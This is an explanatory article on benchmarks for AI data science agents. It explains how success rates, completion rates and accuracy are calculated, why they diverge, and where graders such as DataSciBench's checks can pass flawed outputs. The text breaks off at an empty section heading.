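# Benchmarks for AI agents on end-to-end data science tasks, and why their pass rates, completion rates and sub-task scores diverge

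## What data science agent benchmarks test and how a run is scored

Data science is the work of turning raw data into findings, charts or forecasts that someone can act on. A data science agent is a language model that does this work through code: it plans an analysis, writes a program, runs it, reads the output and continues until it stops or reaches a limit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each consisting of a plain-language request and its data files. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a grading program (the grader) scores what the agent produces. There are several kinds of score, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

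### From a request to a grade

In an invented but ordinary task, a shop gives an agent a file of last year's orders and asks for four things: a clean copy without duplicate orders or rows that lack a price, the average order value in each region, a bar chart of those averages, and a model that predicts which customers in a second file will order again. The request also names the files the agent must save. Each of the four is a sub-task, or step.

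The agent now enters a loop. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version, used in a software framework that runs several data science benchmarks through one interface. At each turn the model writes its reasoning and a block of Python code. The framework runs the code in a Jupyter kernel, a Python session that keeps its variables between turns, and sends the output back to the model. In the shop's task, the first turn might print the column names, the second count the missing prices and the third delete those rows. The agent can read the original data but cannot alter it, and it saves its own files in a separate workspace. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or a results file, or when it runs out of time. The framework then grades the outputs in a fresh process, so that nothing the agent left in memory can interfere with the grading.

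Some benchmarks keep the loop but change the environment. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a complete Ubuntu desktop with a code editor, notebooks and a browser. The model receives a screenshot and responds with a click or some typing, for at most 15 actions per run.

The grader compares the agent's outputs with a reference called the ground truth. The main diagram of *DSBench* (2024) shows it last, after the task description, the data files and the agent's run. For the shop's task, the ground truth would include the correct number of rows after cleaning, the correct averages and the heights of the bars. For the prediction step, it would be the list of customers who ordered again, which the benchmark's builders hide from the agent.

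Benchmarks get their reference answers in different ways. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025), a survey of evaluation tools, reports that experienced annotators made the reference tables and charts for the DA-Code benchmark. For InfiAgent-DABench, GPT-4 wrote the questions and OpenAI's Advanced Data Analysis tool produced the reference answers. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2025) made the reference answers for *DataSciBench* by sampling outputs from language models and then checking them by hand. These answers all come from earlier analyses, which can contain mistakes.

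### Four questions about one run

A grader can ask four questions about the shop's task, and most of the published measures answer one of them.

The easiest check is whether the code ran. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, a survey by Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), lists the executable-code ratio, which is the share of generated scripts that finish without an error. This is a weak test of an analysis. Another survey, *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), notes that a database query can be valid, run without an error and still select the wrong column.

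Next, the grader checks for a readable output, which means a predictions file that it can load and that has the required columns. A file of random guesses passes this check, as does one that predicts every customer will return.

The grader can also check each step separately. Each check is code that tests one output of one sub-task, for instance by counting the rows of the cleaned file and comparing the count with the ground truth. If the agent cleans the file properly, gets the averages right and draws the chart, but never trains a model, it passes three checks out of four.

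The last measure is whether the whole task is correct. The same run fails this measure and gets the same result as if the agent had done nothing.

One grading script often applies several of these in sequence. In a DSAgentBench task on correlation, the script checks that the output file exists, loads the coefficient from it, and tests whether it is within 0.01 of the expected value.

Success on one of the four questions does not always imply success on the ones before it. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, records separately whether a run terminated normally, whether it produced output the grader could score, and whether the result was correct. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a run can produce the correct final state and then exit abnormally. Such a run still counts as an official success, but not as a clean run.

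Step checks and the final result can also disagree. An agent might filter out the bad rows in memory and report the correct averages but never save the cleaned file. A grader that checks only the averages would pass this run, while one that checks for every file would mark a step as missing.

Researchers disagree about which kind of grading deserves more weight. Testini and colleagues accept step-by-step grading for testing whether an agent can replace a human who works in the usual way. But they want more benchmarks that score the end result, because grading against the human sequence of steps gives no credit for a better route. By contrast, *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* warns that an early error may surface only several steps later, and that a correct-looking answer may rest on the wrong evidence. The choice seems to depend on who is reading the score. A shop owner who wants the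 averages is unaffected if the agent skips an intermediate file, but a developer who wants to know where runs go wrong learns very little from the final answer alone.

### Why an analysis is harder to grade than a program

Every part of the shop's task is less clear-cut than sorting a list. A sorting function has one right output for every input, and a few tests will usually expose a faulty version.

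For the cleaning step, the request was to delete rows without a price. If it had been only to "clean the data", the agent could have deleted those rows, filled in the median price or estimated each price from other orders of the same product. An analyst could defend any of these choices, and each can change the averages.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) shows how much such choices can affect results. It starts from an earlier study in which 29 human teams analysed the same data on whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran and colleagues then ran the exercise with AI agents, using four language models and three datasets, and fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate in advance. An AI auditor that screened for invalid methods passed 3,303 of the 4,946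 runs. The runs that passed still disagreed, on one dataset even about the direction of the effect. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods and ways of calculating standard errors. Some of the spread is artificial, since certain prompts told the agent to look for supporting results. Even so, a benchmark that treated any one of these analyses as the correct answer would have failed many competent ones.

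To make grading reliable, benchmarks usually narrow each question until only one answer is correct. One InfiAgent-DABench question, which Testini and colleagues reproduce, concerns the relation between GDP per capita and life expectancy, and it specifies both linear regression and the statistic that determines the answer. Such questions don't test the choice of method, which is a large part of an analyst's job. BLADE, a benchmark of research questions, instead collects several expert solutions and gives credit for steps that match any of them, though an approach that none of the experts thought of still earns nothing.

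Outputs also vary in form. An agent may report the averages as numbers, as text or in a table with an extra column, and the chart is an image. DA-Code's grader compares only the elements that the instructions specify, such as the required columns or the numbers behind a plot, and these must match exactly. DSAgentBench's scripts check for axis labels, titles, legends and the correct mapping of data to the chart. In about a tenth of its tasks, a language model also judges the output, but only after the fixed checks.

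Later steps also depend on earlier ones. If the agent leaves duplicate orders in the cleaned file, the averages shift, the bars have the wrong heights and the model trains on faulty rows, so one mistake can fail four checks. DSEval, a benchmark from 2024, tests this dependence with chains of problems in which each problem starts from the variables that the previous one left in memory. It reports more than one pass rate, and these differ partly in how they treat errors that spread from an earlier problem.

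The prediction step poses its own scoring problem because models are better or worse by degree, not simply right or wrong. DSAgentBench sets a minimum, for example an F1 score of 0.7, so models scoring 0.71 and 0.95 both pass. F1 combines a classifier's missed cases and false alarms in one number between 0 and 1. DA-Code instead gives partial credit in proportion to the improvement over a baseline. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, observe that most agent benchmarks reduce a run to a single pass or fail, even when the task produces a quantity. Their example is a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task in which the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time, compares it with a limit and discards the measurement.

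### From a few lines of code to a whole desktop

The early benchmarks avoided most of these problems by staying small. DS-1000, from 2022, contains 1,000 problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow, which its builders altered so that models could not just recall the published answers. The model fills in a piece of code, with no agent loop. Ouyang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *DSCodeBench* that the average DS-1000 reference solution is 3.6 lines long and that each problem has about two tests or fewer. InfiAgent-DABench followed in 2024 with closed questions about data tables, which an agent answers by running code. DA-Code, DSBench and MLE-bench appeared the same year. MLE-bench uses past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model.

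DataSciBench (2025) puts several sub-tasks into one request and scores each of them. By 2026 the tasks had grown into whole workflows. Those in DSAgentBench average four to five analytical steps and may involve a browser or a database as well as code. AgenticDataBench (2026) labels each task with the skills it needs, such as handling missing data, so that researchers can see which skills an agent lacks.

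| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | What the grader examines | Headline measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 2022 | 1,000 | Short code, through tests and required function calls | Share of problems solved | Testini and colleagues |
| InfiAgent-DABench | 2024 | 257 | Answers to closed questions about tables | Share of questions with every part correct | Testini and colleagues |
| DA-Code | 2024 | 500 | Tables, charts, text files and predictions | Overall score | Testini and colleagues; Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues |
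| DSBench | 2024 | 466 analysis, 74 modeling | Written answers; submitted predictive models | Accuracy for analysis; task success and gap to a reference for modeling | Testini and colleagues; Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | 2024 | 75 | Predictions, against a human leaderboard | Medals | Testini and colleagues; Dong and colleagues |
| DataSciBench | 2025 | 222 | The output of each sub-task, through 519 test cases | Success rate, completion rate and a composite score | Zhang and colleagues |
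| DSAgentBench | 2026 | 275 | Files, charts and models left on a desktop | Share of tasks that score at least 0.95 out of 1 | Rahman, Islam and colleagues |

Task counts can differ between sources. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 benchmarks and gives 311 questions for InfiAgent-DABench, while both 2025 surveys give 257.

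### The same names for different measures

Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues surveyed 45 data science agents and sorted the measures into five groups: correctness of single tasks, success of the whole pipeline, reliability over repeated runs, quality of the outputs, and efficiency. They conclude that the field lacks unified standards and that its metrics are fragmented. Their own pipeline group mixes different kinds of measures. It includes the success rate, which covers the whole task, the completion rate, which adds up credit for steps, and the valid-submission rate, which can count a file even if its contents are meaningless.

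Benchmarks use the same names for different measures. In DataSciBench, a run succeeds when every check passes. In DSAgentBench, it succeeds when its score reaches 0.95. In DSBench's modeling tasks, it succeeds when the agent builds and submits a model without a bug, even if the model predicts poorly, and prediction quality is measured separately. "Accuracy" also has several meanings. In InfiAgent-DABench, it is the share of questions answered correctly. In DSAgentBench's results tables, it is another name for the success rate. In the shop's fourth sub-task, it would be the share of customers whose behavior the trained model predicted correctly.

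Nie and colleagues note that benchmarks also differ in task formats and the environments where the code runs, which makes them hard to compare fairly. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, recommends reporting every metric with its success threshold, partial-credit rule, comparison baseline and the source of any weights. Without the partial-credit rule, a reader cannot tell why the shop's run, with three sound outputs and no model, scores 75 percent in one results table and zero in another.

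## How success rate, completion rate and accuracy are calculated

Each rate is a fraction, and the rates differ in what they count. In their simplest form they are:

- success rate = runs in which every required check passes ÷ all runs
- completion rate = points earned over all steps ÷ points available
- valid-output rate = runs that leave an output the grader can read ÷ all runs
- accuracy of answers = answers that match the ground truth ÷ all answers
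- accuracy of a trained model = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

A run cannot pass every check without a readable output, so the success rate never exceeds the valid-output rate. The completion rate can be higher or lower than the valid-output rate. If the grader checks only for a predictions file, the shop's run has no valid output but a completion rate of 75 percent. An agent that only saves a file of random guesses has a valid output but may not have completed any steps.

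Many benchmarks run each task several times to reduce the effect of chance. A task's success rate is the share of its runs that succeed, and the benchmark averages these rates over all tasks. Zhang and colleagues run every DataSciBench task ten times. Their formula comes from pass@k, a measure for repeated attempts. With k set to 1, it gives the share of runs that succeed, so seven successes in ten runs give a rate of 0.7.

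### Points for each step

In *Data Interpreter*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced the completion rate that DataSciBench later adapted. Their agent, also called Data Interpreter, splits a request into a graph of dependent steps and revises the graph when a step fails. To test it, they built ML-Benchmark, a set of machine-learning tasks with data from Kaggle and a list of steps for each task.

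Every step scores 0, 1 or 2. A missing step scores 0, and so does a failed one. A step that the agent carries out without complying with the requirements scores 1, and a step that it carries out as required scores 2. Optional steps don't count. The completion rate of a task with T scored steps is then:

completion rate = sum of the step scores ÷ (2 × T)

Suppose the agent in the shop's task cleans the file and calculates the averages correctly, draws a line chart instead of the requested bar chart, and trains no model. It earns 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5 points out of 8, or 62.5 percent. With pass/fail checks, the same run would earn 50 percent because the line chart would fail.

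The middle score makes the measure finer but the total harder to interpret. On a task with six scored steps, an agent that skips one step earns 10 out of 12 points, and so does an agent that does all six but departs from the instructions in two. If the skipped step was training the model, these are very different results for someone who wanted a forecast. The formula also gives every step the same weight, so loading the data counts as much as building the model.

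Hong and colleagues use a separate score for how well a trained model predicts, since completion rate does not measure that either. They leave metrics unchanged when higher values are better, as with accuracy or F1. When lower values are better, as with a prediction error s, they convert the value to 1 ÷ (1 + s), so an error of 0.25 becomes a score of 0.8.

The two scores can be far apart. In a task based on a Kaggle competition run by the bank Santander, which involved predicting the value of customers' transactions, the agent OpenInterpreter had a completion rate of 0.88 and a predictive score of 0. The zero probably means that there were no usable predictions to score, since 1 ÷ (1 + s) approaches zero only as the error grows without limit. Across the seven tasks in Hong and colleagues' results, OpenInterpreter had a slightly higher average completion rate than another agent, AutoGen (0.90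 against 0.88), but a much lower predictive score (0.63 against 0.83).

Predictive scores can vary even when an agent completes every required step. Data Interpreter did so in all seven tasks, but its predictive scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

### Three accuracies from the same answers

Another complication is how to average over tasks of different lengths. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) illustrate this clearly in *InfiAgent-DABench*, where they calculated three accuracies from one set of answers.

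Many of the benchmark's closed questions have several parts. In one, the agent must test whether the danceability and energy of songs are correlated and report the correlation coefficient, a p-value (a measure of how easily chance alone could produce such a correlation) and a label of linear, nonlinear or none. A program extracts each part and accepts only an exact match with the reference answer. Hu and colleagues chose this format because GPT-4 did poorly in a pilot as a judge of answers to open-ended questions. On a four-point scale, its ratings matched those of human experts only about 67 percent of the time.

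Exact matching is reliable but sensitive to formatting. Most of the models did not follow the answer format closely, so GPT-3.5 first rewrites each response into the required form. Without this step, performance fell by about 6 percent for GPT-4 and by up to 32 percent for Mistral-7B, a small model. Much of that loss would have come from formatting, but readers of the results table would have mistaken it for bad analysis.

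Hu and colleagues define the three accuracies as follows:

- Accuracy by Questions is the share of questions with every part right.
- Proportional Accuracy by Subquestions is the share of parts right within each question, averaged over the questions.
- Uniform Accuracy by Subquestions is the number of parts right in the whole benchmark, divided by the number of parts.

If each question is treated as a task and its parts as steps, Accuracy by Questions is a success rate, while Proportional Accuracy and Uniform Accuracy are completion rates with pass/fail steps. Proportional Accuracy averages the completion rates of individual tasks, so every task counts equally. Uniform Accuracy pools the steps from all tasks, so tasks with more steps count more.

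Hong and colleagues reproduce one of the hard questions, which has ten parts, each a statistic on the number of trips in a day. Suppose an agent gets nine of the ten parts right and also answers a one-part question correctly. It has answered one of the two questions entirely correctly, or 50 percent. Its per-task average is (0.9 + 1) ÷ 2, or 95 percent, and its pooled average is 10 ÷ 11, or 91 percent.

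The paper reports the strict accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if every part is right. The project's website lists all three measures for each model, but two of its column headings seem to be swapped. The figures under "Accuracy by Questions" are higher than those under "Proportional Accuracy" for almost every model, which is impossible under the formulas. The table below lists the lower figures as whole-question accuracy, where they match the accuracies in the first version of the paper. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are included only to show how the measures behave.

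| Model | Whole questions right | Parts right, averaged per question | Parts right, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.60% | 78.72% | 79.01% |
| DAAgent-34B | 60.77% | 67.50% | 62.98% |
| Abab5.5-Chat | 60.13% | 65.94% | 64.27% |
| Gemini Pro | 53.38% | 58.32% | 51.93% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 49.20% | 54.02% | 51.38% |
| DAAgent-7B | 49.02% | 57.63% | 54.19% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 27.27% | 27.27% | 16.00% |

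The order of the models depends on the column. Gemini Pro leads DAAgent-7B by more than four points on whole questions and by less than one point on the per-question average, but trails it by more than two points on the pooled average. Mixtral and DAAgent-7B are almost level on whole questions but 3.6 points apart on the per-question average.

These gaps are small compared with those that longer tasks can produce. The 311 questions in this version of the benchmark have 548 parts, fewer than two per question on average. On a one-part question, partial credit and all-or-nothing grading give the same score.

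Gemini Pro's row also shows a larger share of whole questions right than of parts. This can happen when parts are pooled across questions, because questions with more parts then count for more. Suppose an agent faces two tasks, one with a single step and one with nine. If it passes the single step and fails the other nine, its success rate is 50 percent (one task out of two) and its pooled completion rate is 10 percent (one step out of ten). If it instead fails the short task and completes the long one, its success rate is still 50 percent, but its pooled completion rate is 90 percent. The per-task completion rate is 50 percent in both cases.

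Qwen-7B-Chat comes close to this pattern. It got 27.27 percent of the 311 questions right, or about 85, and 16 percent of the 548 parts, or about 88. Unless the entry contains an error, nearly every question it got right had only one part. Its whole-question and per-question scores are also identical, so it earned no partial credit on the questions it got wrong.

A per-task average is useful for estimating how far an agent gets with a typical request, and a pooled average for estimating how much of the total work it does. Pooling gives a few long tasks a lot of weight, so benchmarks whose tasks vary widely in length have reason to publish both averages.

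Accuracy also depends on which questions are used. Expert screening reduced InfiAgent-DABench to 257 questions, and on that set Hu and colleagues report a whole-question accuracy of 78.99 percent for GPT-4, up from 74.60 percent. Hong and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 on the 257 questions themselves and got 75.21 percent. Hu and colleagues' published conference abstract counts 603 questions from 124 files. Accuracy figures for InfiAgent-DABench may therefore differ by several points, even for the same model and the same definition of accuracy.

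### What a completion rate implies about success

Readers often have only the success rate or the completion rate. They can use it to calculate a range for the other, but that range is wide for long tasks.

Two agents can have the same completion rate but different success rates. Suppose each attempts five tasks of five steps, with pass/fail grading, and passes 20 of the 25 steps, for a completion rate of 80 percent. The first agent misses the last step of every task, so its success rate is zero. The second solves four tasks and gets nothing right in the fifth, so its success rate is 80 percent. Someone who needs finished analyses would choose the second agent, but an analyst who can easily supply the missing last step might prefer the first.

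The general limits follow from counting failed steps. If there are N tasks with T steps each and the completion rate is c, then N × T × (1 − c) steps fail. Each unsuccessful task contains between 1 and T failed steps.

- If the failures are packed together as tightly as possible, each unsuccessful task contains T of them. That makes N × (1 − c) unsuccessful tasks, and the success rate is c.
- If they are spread as thinly as possible, each unsuccessful task contains just one. That makes N × T × (1 − c) unsuccessful tasks, or all N if the number comes out larger. The success rate is 1 − T(1 − c), or zero if this is negative.

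The success rate therefore lies between max(0, 1 − T(1 − c)) and c. In the example with five steps (T = 5) and 80 percent completion (c = 0.8), the limits are 0 and 80 percent. One agent's success rate is at the lower limit and the other's is at the upper limit.

If each task has T steps, a completion rate guarantees that at least one task succeeded only if it is higher than 1 − 1/T, which is 80 percent for five-step tasks and 90 percent for ten-step tasks. Tasks in DSAgentBench average four to five analytical steps, so a completion rate can be consistent with a wide range of success rates even outside extreme cases.

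The success rate also limits the completion rate. If an agent succeeds on a share s of tasks with T steps each, its completion rate is at least s, because every successful task is complete. It is at most 1 − (1 − s)/T, because every unsuccessful task lacks at least one step. An agent that solves half of a set of five-step tasks could therefore have a completion rate anywhere from 50 to 90 percent.

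Partial points widen the range further. When each step is scored 0, 1 or 2, a task can miss full marks by a single point out of 2T, so if success requires a 2 on every step, the lower limit on the success rate drops to 1 − 2T(1 − c). For example, an agent that carries out all five steps of every task but violates an instruction in one step of each earns 9 points out of 10 every time. Its completion rate is 90 percent and its success rate is zero. With pass/fail steps, a completion rate of 90 percent on five-step tasks would guarantee a success rate of at least 50 percent.

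When tasks differ in length, the upper limit still holds for a per-task average, because a successful task adds a full point to both rates and an unsuccessful one adds nothing to the success rate. The lower limit also holds if T is the length of the longest task. The upper limit can fail for a pooled average, as it did with the one-step and nine-step tasks.

This gives a quick way to check published figures. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 66.22 percent and a completion rate of 44.46 percent for one model, GLM-4.6. A per-task average over the same runs and checks cannot produce that pair, so either the completion rate is pooled or the two rates come from different runs or checks.

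### How errors combine

Between the two limits, the success rate depends on how an agent's errors are distributed across tasks. The usual starting assumption is that errors are independent, meaning that failing one step makes failure on the others neither more nor less likely. If an agent passes each step with probability p, it then passes all T steps with probability p^T. For p = 0.9, this is 59 percent for five steps and 35 percent for ten. To succeed on 90 percent of five-step tasks, the agent would have to pass about 98 percent of its steps.

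| Steps per task | Completion rate | Lowest possible success rate | Success rate with independent errors | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 11% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |

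Real errors are rarely independent, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes every step in the easy half of a benchmark and 80 percent of the steps in the hard half, with independent errors in the hard half. Its overall completion rate is 90 percent, as before. It succeeds on all the easy tasks and 33 percent of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is 66 percent instead of 59. At a given completion rate, the success rate is higher when errors cluster in fewer tasks, because several errors in one task cause only that task to fail.

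Some steps also share a cause of failure. In the question with ten statistics on daily trips, the agent must calculate the mean, median, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis (the last two describe the shape of a distribution) before and after filling in missing values. The missing values are in other columns, so the trip statistics should be the same both times. An agent that uses a different convention for kurtosis therefore gets two parts wrong through one mistake. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each of the five statistics right, and always repeats its own result, it answers the whole question correctly 59 percent of the time. If all ten parts were independent, the figure would be 35 percent.

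When a mistake in one step makes later steps fail, the completion rate falls. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five steps if all the earlier ones were correct, but fails every remaining step after its first mistake. Its success rate is still 59 percent, because it must pass all five steps to finish the task. But its chances of passing the individual steps are now 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59 percent, so its completion rate is 74 percent, compared with 90 percent for an agent whose mistakes do not spread.

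Conversely, an agent may handle every step well except for one type, such as saving the results in the right format, and fail that step in task after task. Its errors are then spread across as many tasks as possible, so its success rate falls towards the lower limit, as with the agent that missed the last step of all five tasks.

When a benchmark with tasks of equal length publishes both rates, a reader can tell roughly whether failed steps are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many. The average number of failed steps in an unsuccessful task is T(1 − c) ÷ (1 − s), where T is the number of steps per task, c is the completion rate and s is the success rate. With five steps, 90 percent completion and 80 percent success, the average is 2.5, so failed steps tend to cluster in the same tasks. With 90 percent completion and 50 percent success, the average is exactly one, so correcting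 one step in each unsuccessful task would make it succeed.

### What the words mean in different benchmarks

All of these limits presuppose that success and completion come from the same checks. Across benchmarks, and sometimes within one, they don't.

The weakest criterion for success is that code ran or that the agent produced a file, as in DSBench's modeling tasks. Agents use similar tests internally. Data Interpreter marks a step "Success" when its code runs, whereas ML-Benchmark's graders also check whether the step meets the requirements. *EvoDS* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes new tools for itself and counts a tool as effective if the code runs and the output is valid. Such tests help an agent decide what to do next, but passing them does not show that the analysis is correct.

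In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientists' real requests to agents, a judge assesses the result as a whole. The judge gives a yes-or-no mark for full success, based on whether the user who made the request would be satisfied without any follow-up. The judge also gives an overall score from 0 to 10, which is weighted toward whatever mattered most for the request and is explicitly not an average of the scores for separate qualities. No formula connects such a score to a count of completed steps, so the limits on success and completion do not apply to it.

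These differences also affect comparisons across benchmarks. Yang and colleagues note that the scoring function varies by benchmark and may compare a solution with a reference answer, rank it against other solutions or pass it to a model judge. They report that their agent outperforms open-source competitors by an average of 28.9 percent across four benchmarks. Such an average is a rough sign that an agent is better overall, but it does not correspond to any particular number of additional tasks solved.

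The table lists what the three words count in several benchmarks, and what a single faulty step costs the agent under each definition.

| Word | Benchmark | What it counts | Cost of one faulty step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | DataSciBench | Runs in which every check passes | The whole run | Zhang and colleagues |
| Success | DSAgentBench | Runs that score at least 0.95 out of 1 | The whole run, if the score falls below 0.95 | Rahman, Islam and colleagues |
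| Success | DSBench, modeling tasks | Runs in which the agent submits a model without a bug | Nothing, if the submission is still valid | Testini and colleagues; Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues |
| Success | K-Bench | Runs that would satisfy the user without follow-up | Depends on the judge | *K-Bench* |
| Completion | ML-Benchmark | Points from 0 to 2 for each required step | One or two points out of 2T | Hong and colleagues |
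| Completion | DataSciBench | Points from 0 to 2 for each sub-task with its check | One or two points out of 2T | Zhang and colleagues |
| Accuracy | InfiAgent-DABench | Questions with every part right | The whole question | Hu and colleagues |
| Accuracy | DSAgentBench | The same runs as its success rate | The same as for its success rate | Rahman, Islam and colleagues |
| Accuracy | ML-Benchmark, some tasks | Correct predictions by the trained model | Nothing, unless it makes the predictions worse | Hong and colleagues |

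## How DataSciBench builds, checks and scores its tasks

DataSciBench reports a success rate, a completion rate and several sub-task scores for each model on one set of tasks. For some models, the success rate is higher than the completion rate, which should be impossible if every passing run earns full marks. This is probably because of how the benchmark awards points and counts runs.

DataSciBench has two versions. In the first, from February 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models. In the second, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, they added three models and renamed the basic unit of grading, but kept the tasks and the original models' scores. Their project website still describes the 2025 version.

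### Where the tasks come from

Of the 222 tasks, called "prompts" in the benchmark, 167 are rewritten problems from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose problems come with test cases. The other 55 are requests that users typed into the online coding assistant CodeGeeX, prompts that experts wrote, and prompts that a language model wrote after seeing human examples.

Zhang and colleagues kept requests that contained terms such as "machine learning" or "data visualization". They dropped requests to rewrite code, find errors or explain basic concepts. Experts then corrected the remaining prompts, put them into a standard format and made sure each had data to work on. Where they had no public dataset, they generated random data.

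The standard format names the input files and the files the agent must save, because the grader looks for outputs by name. One BigCodeBench problem originally required a function that returns a list of plots in memory. The rewritten version gives the location of the sales files and a filename for each saved image. Another prompt, about the Global Terrorism Database, began as a long paragraph covering cleaning, statistics, charts and clusters. It became six numbered steps, each with its own input and output file.

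The format makes outputs easy to find, but it doesn't always specify what they should contain. In one reviewed prompt, the agent has to fill in weights "reasonably" from height and region in a table of 36 people with missing values. It could use regional averages, a regression or the nearest similar person. In a prompt about aerial formations, the agent has to cut time series into windows of length l with step size s, but neither value is given. Agents that choose different windows will save files with different numbers of rows, so a single reference file cannot match them all.

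### How a task gets its checks and reference answers

DataSciBench sorts the work into six types:

- data cleaning and preprocessing
- data exploration and statistics
- data visualization
- predictive modeling
- data mining and pattern recognition
- interpretability and report generation

A prompt can combine several of these types. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, selects the types worth testing, chooses something to measure for each and writes the grading code. This produces a set of triples, each of which works as one check. The first part of a triple is one of the six types, the second is the quantity to measure, such as data completeness, and the third is the code that measures it. Zhang and colleagues called the triple Task-Function-Code in 2025 and Intention-Function-Code in 2026, but its parts are the same in both versions.

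GPT-4o-mini proposed many functions, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them into categories and kept about five for each type, 25 in all. The 222 prompts have 519 checks, an average of 2.3 each. In the completion formula, T is the number of checks, not the number of steps in the request. If a step has no check, doing it badly does not lower the agent's completion rate unless the mistake affects another output that is checked.

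The reference answers also started with GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues sampled several programs for each prompt and ran them. For a BigCodeBench prompt, an answer had to pass all the original test cases, and a person then checked it again. The other 55 prompts had no test cases, so the team used self-consistency, which samples several answers and prefers the most common one. Six of the paper's authors then checked the prompts assigned to them, including the grading code and final outputs, and three of them discussed doubtful cases.

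The most frequent answer can still be wrong if the samples share a mistake, so the reference answers for these 55 prompts depend heavily on the authors' review. GPT-4o-mini, which generated the samples, was also one of the models tested, and it passed every check in only 12.7 percent of its runs on these prompts. The authors may have corrected many of the samples, or the model's output may vary widely between attempts. If the output does vary widely, a failed check would sometimes mean only that the agent had made a different reasonable choice.

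Zhang and colleagues also describe problems they had while generating the test cases. They gave GPT-4o a well-known penguin dataset with some columns missing, and it wrote code for the missing columns anyway, probably because it had memorized the full dataset. Models also assumed that two tables shared a column without looking at all the columns, and chose the wrong text encoding for files in Chinese. Changing the prompts fixed most of these problems.

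### From a measurement to a pass

Each check reduces its measurement to pass or fail. The published rules include these:

| What the check measures | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|
| Number of rows or columns after cleaning | Equal to the reference |
| Number of empty cells | Zero |
| Share of empty cells | Equal to the reference |
| Number of outliers | Equal to the reference |
| Mean squared error of the data | Threshold of 0.05 |
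| Silhouette score of a clustering | Threshold of 0.5 |
| F1, accuracy or R-squared of a trained model | Threshold of 0.9 |
| Accuracy of association rules | Threshold of 0.9 |

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between two sets of numbers. The silhouette score runs from -1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are compact and well separated. R-squared measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model explains, and equals 1 when the fit is perfect.

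For clusterings and trained models, the rules list two conditions without explaining how they combine: the agent's score must meet the fixed threshold in the table, and it must be at least as high as the reference score. If the reference model has an R-squared of 0.62, an agent's model with 0.65 beats the reference but misses the fixed threshold of 0.9. That threshold would be especially hard to meet on randomly generated data. If the columns have no real relationship, no sound model can reach 0.9 on new data, but an agent could still match a reference model that had also learned nothing.

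The one published check of this kind uses only the comparison. It is for a marketing spending task in which a file holds the parameters of a simple sales model. The code calculates R-squared with the agent's parameters and with the reference parameters, and the agent passes if its R-squared is at least as high as the reference value. The illustration shows two parameters, a and b, but the code uses only the first number in the file, so it does not test the full model.

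The example that Zhang and colleagues use to explain the triples has a more basic weakness. The agent receives a chemical analysis of Italian wines with 14 columns, including alcohol, color intensity and the type of wine. It must draw a stacked bar chart of the types against the other attributes, save the chart as an image and store the processed data in a separate file. The published check belongs to the cleaning type and measures data completeness in three steps:

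1. It loads the reference file and divides the number of non-empty cells by the number of all cells.
2. It does the same for the agent's file.
3. It returns a pass if the two shares are equal.

The code never compares the values themselves. Suppose the reference file has no empty cells. An agent could set every alcohol reading to zero, shuffle the wine types or save only one row and still pass, because none of its cells would be empty. An agent that left one cell blank but saved every other value correctly would fail.

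DataSciBench's chart checks may not catch wrong numbers. One of the main ones, visualization completeness, only tests whether the image file exists. A model judge also grades some charts.

### How checks turn into points

The completion rate uses Data Interpreter's scale, which gives each step 0, 1 or 2 points. But the checks return only pass or fail, and the paper does not explain how a step would receive 1 point.

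A note in Zhang and colleagues' code repository describes an older calculation of the completion rate that does not use the ground truth and therefore reaches at most 0.5. This suggests that a step earns one point when its code runs and a second when its output agrees with the reference.

The repository's sample output shows that the first point may mean little. The agent has to fine-tune a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, check that the evaluation data exists and write a report on the model's performance. The log marks all three steps as successful, but in the first the agent only loads a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model. In the second, it fails to find the data file and prints an error message. In the third, it saves a PDF report with an accuracy of 0.85, which the code labels as sample data.

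The agent framework also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues ran the models inside Data Interpreter, which requires a plan in a strict JSON format before any analysis begins. CodeLlama-34B often wrote its plan in another form, and its success rate was 0.9 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the smaller CodeLlama-13B. The 34B model's score is a poor measure of how well it can analyse data, because many of its runs failed at the planning stage.

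### Results by source

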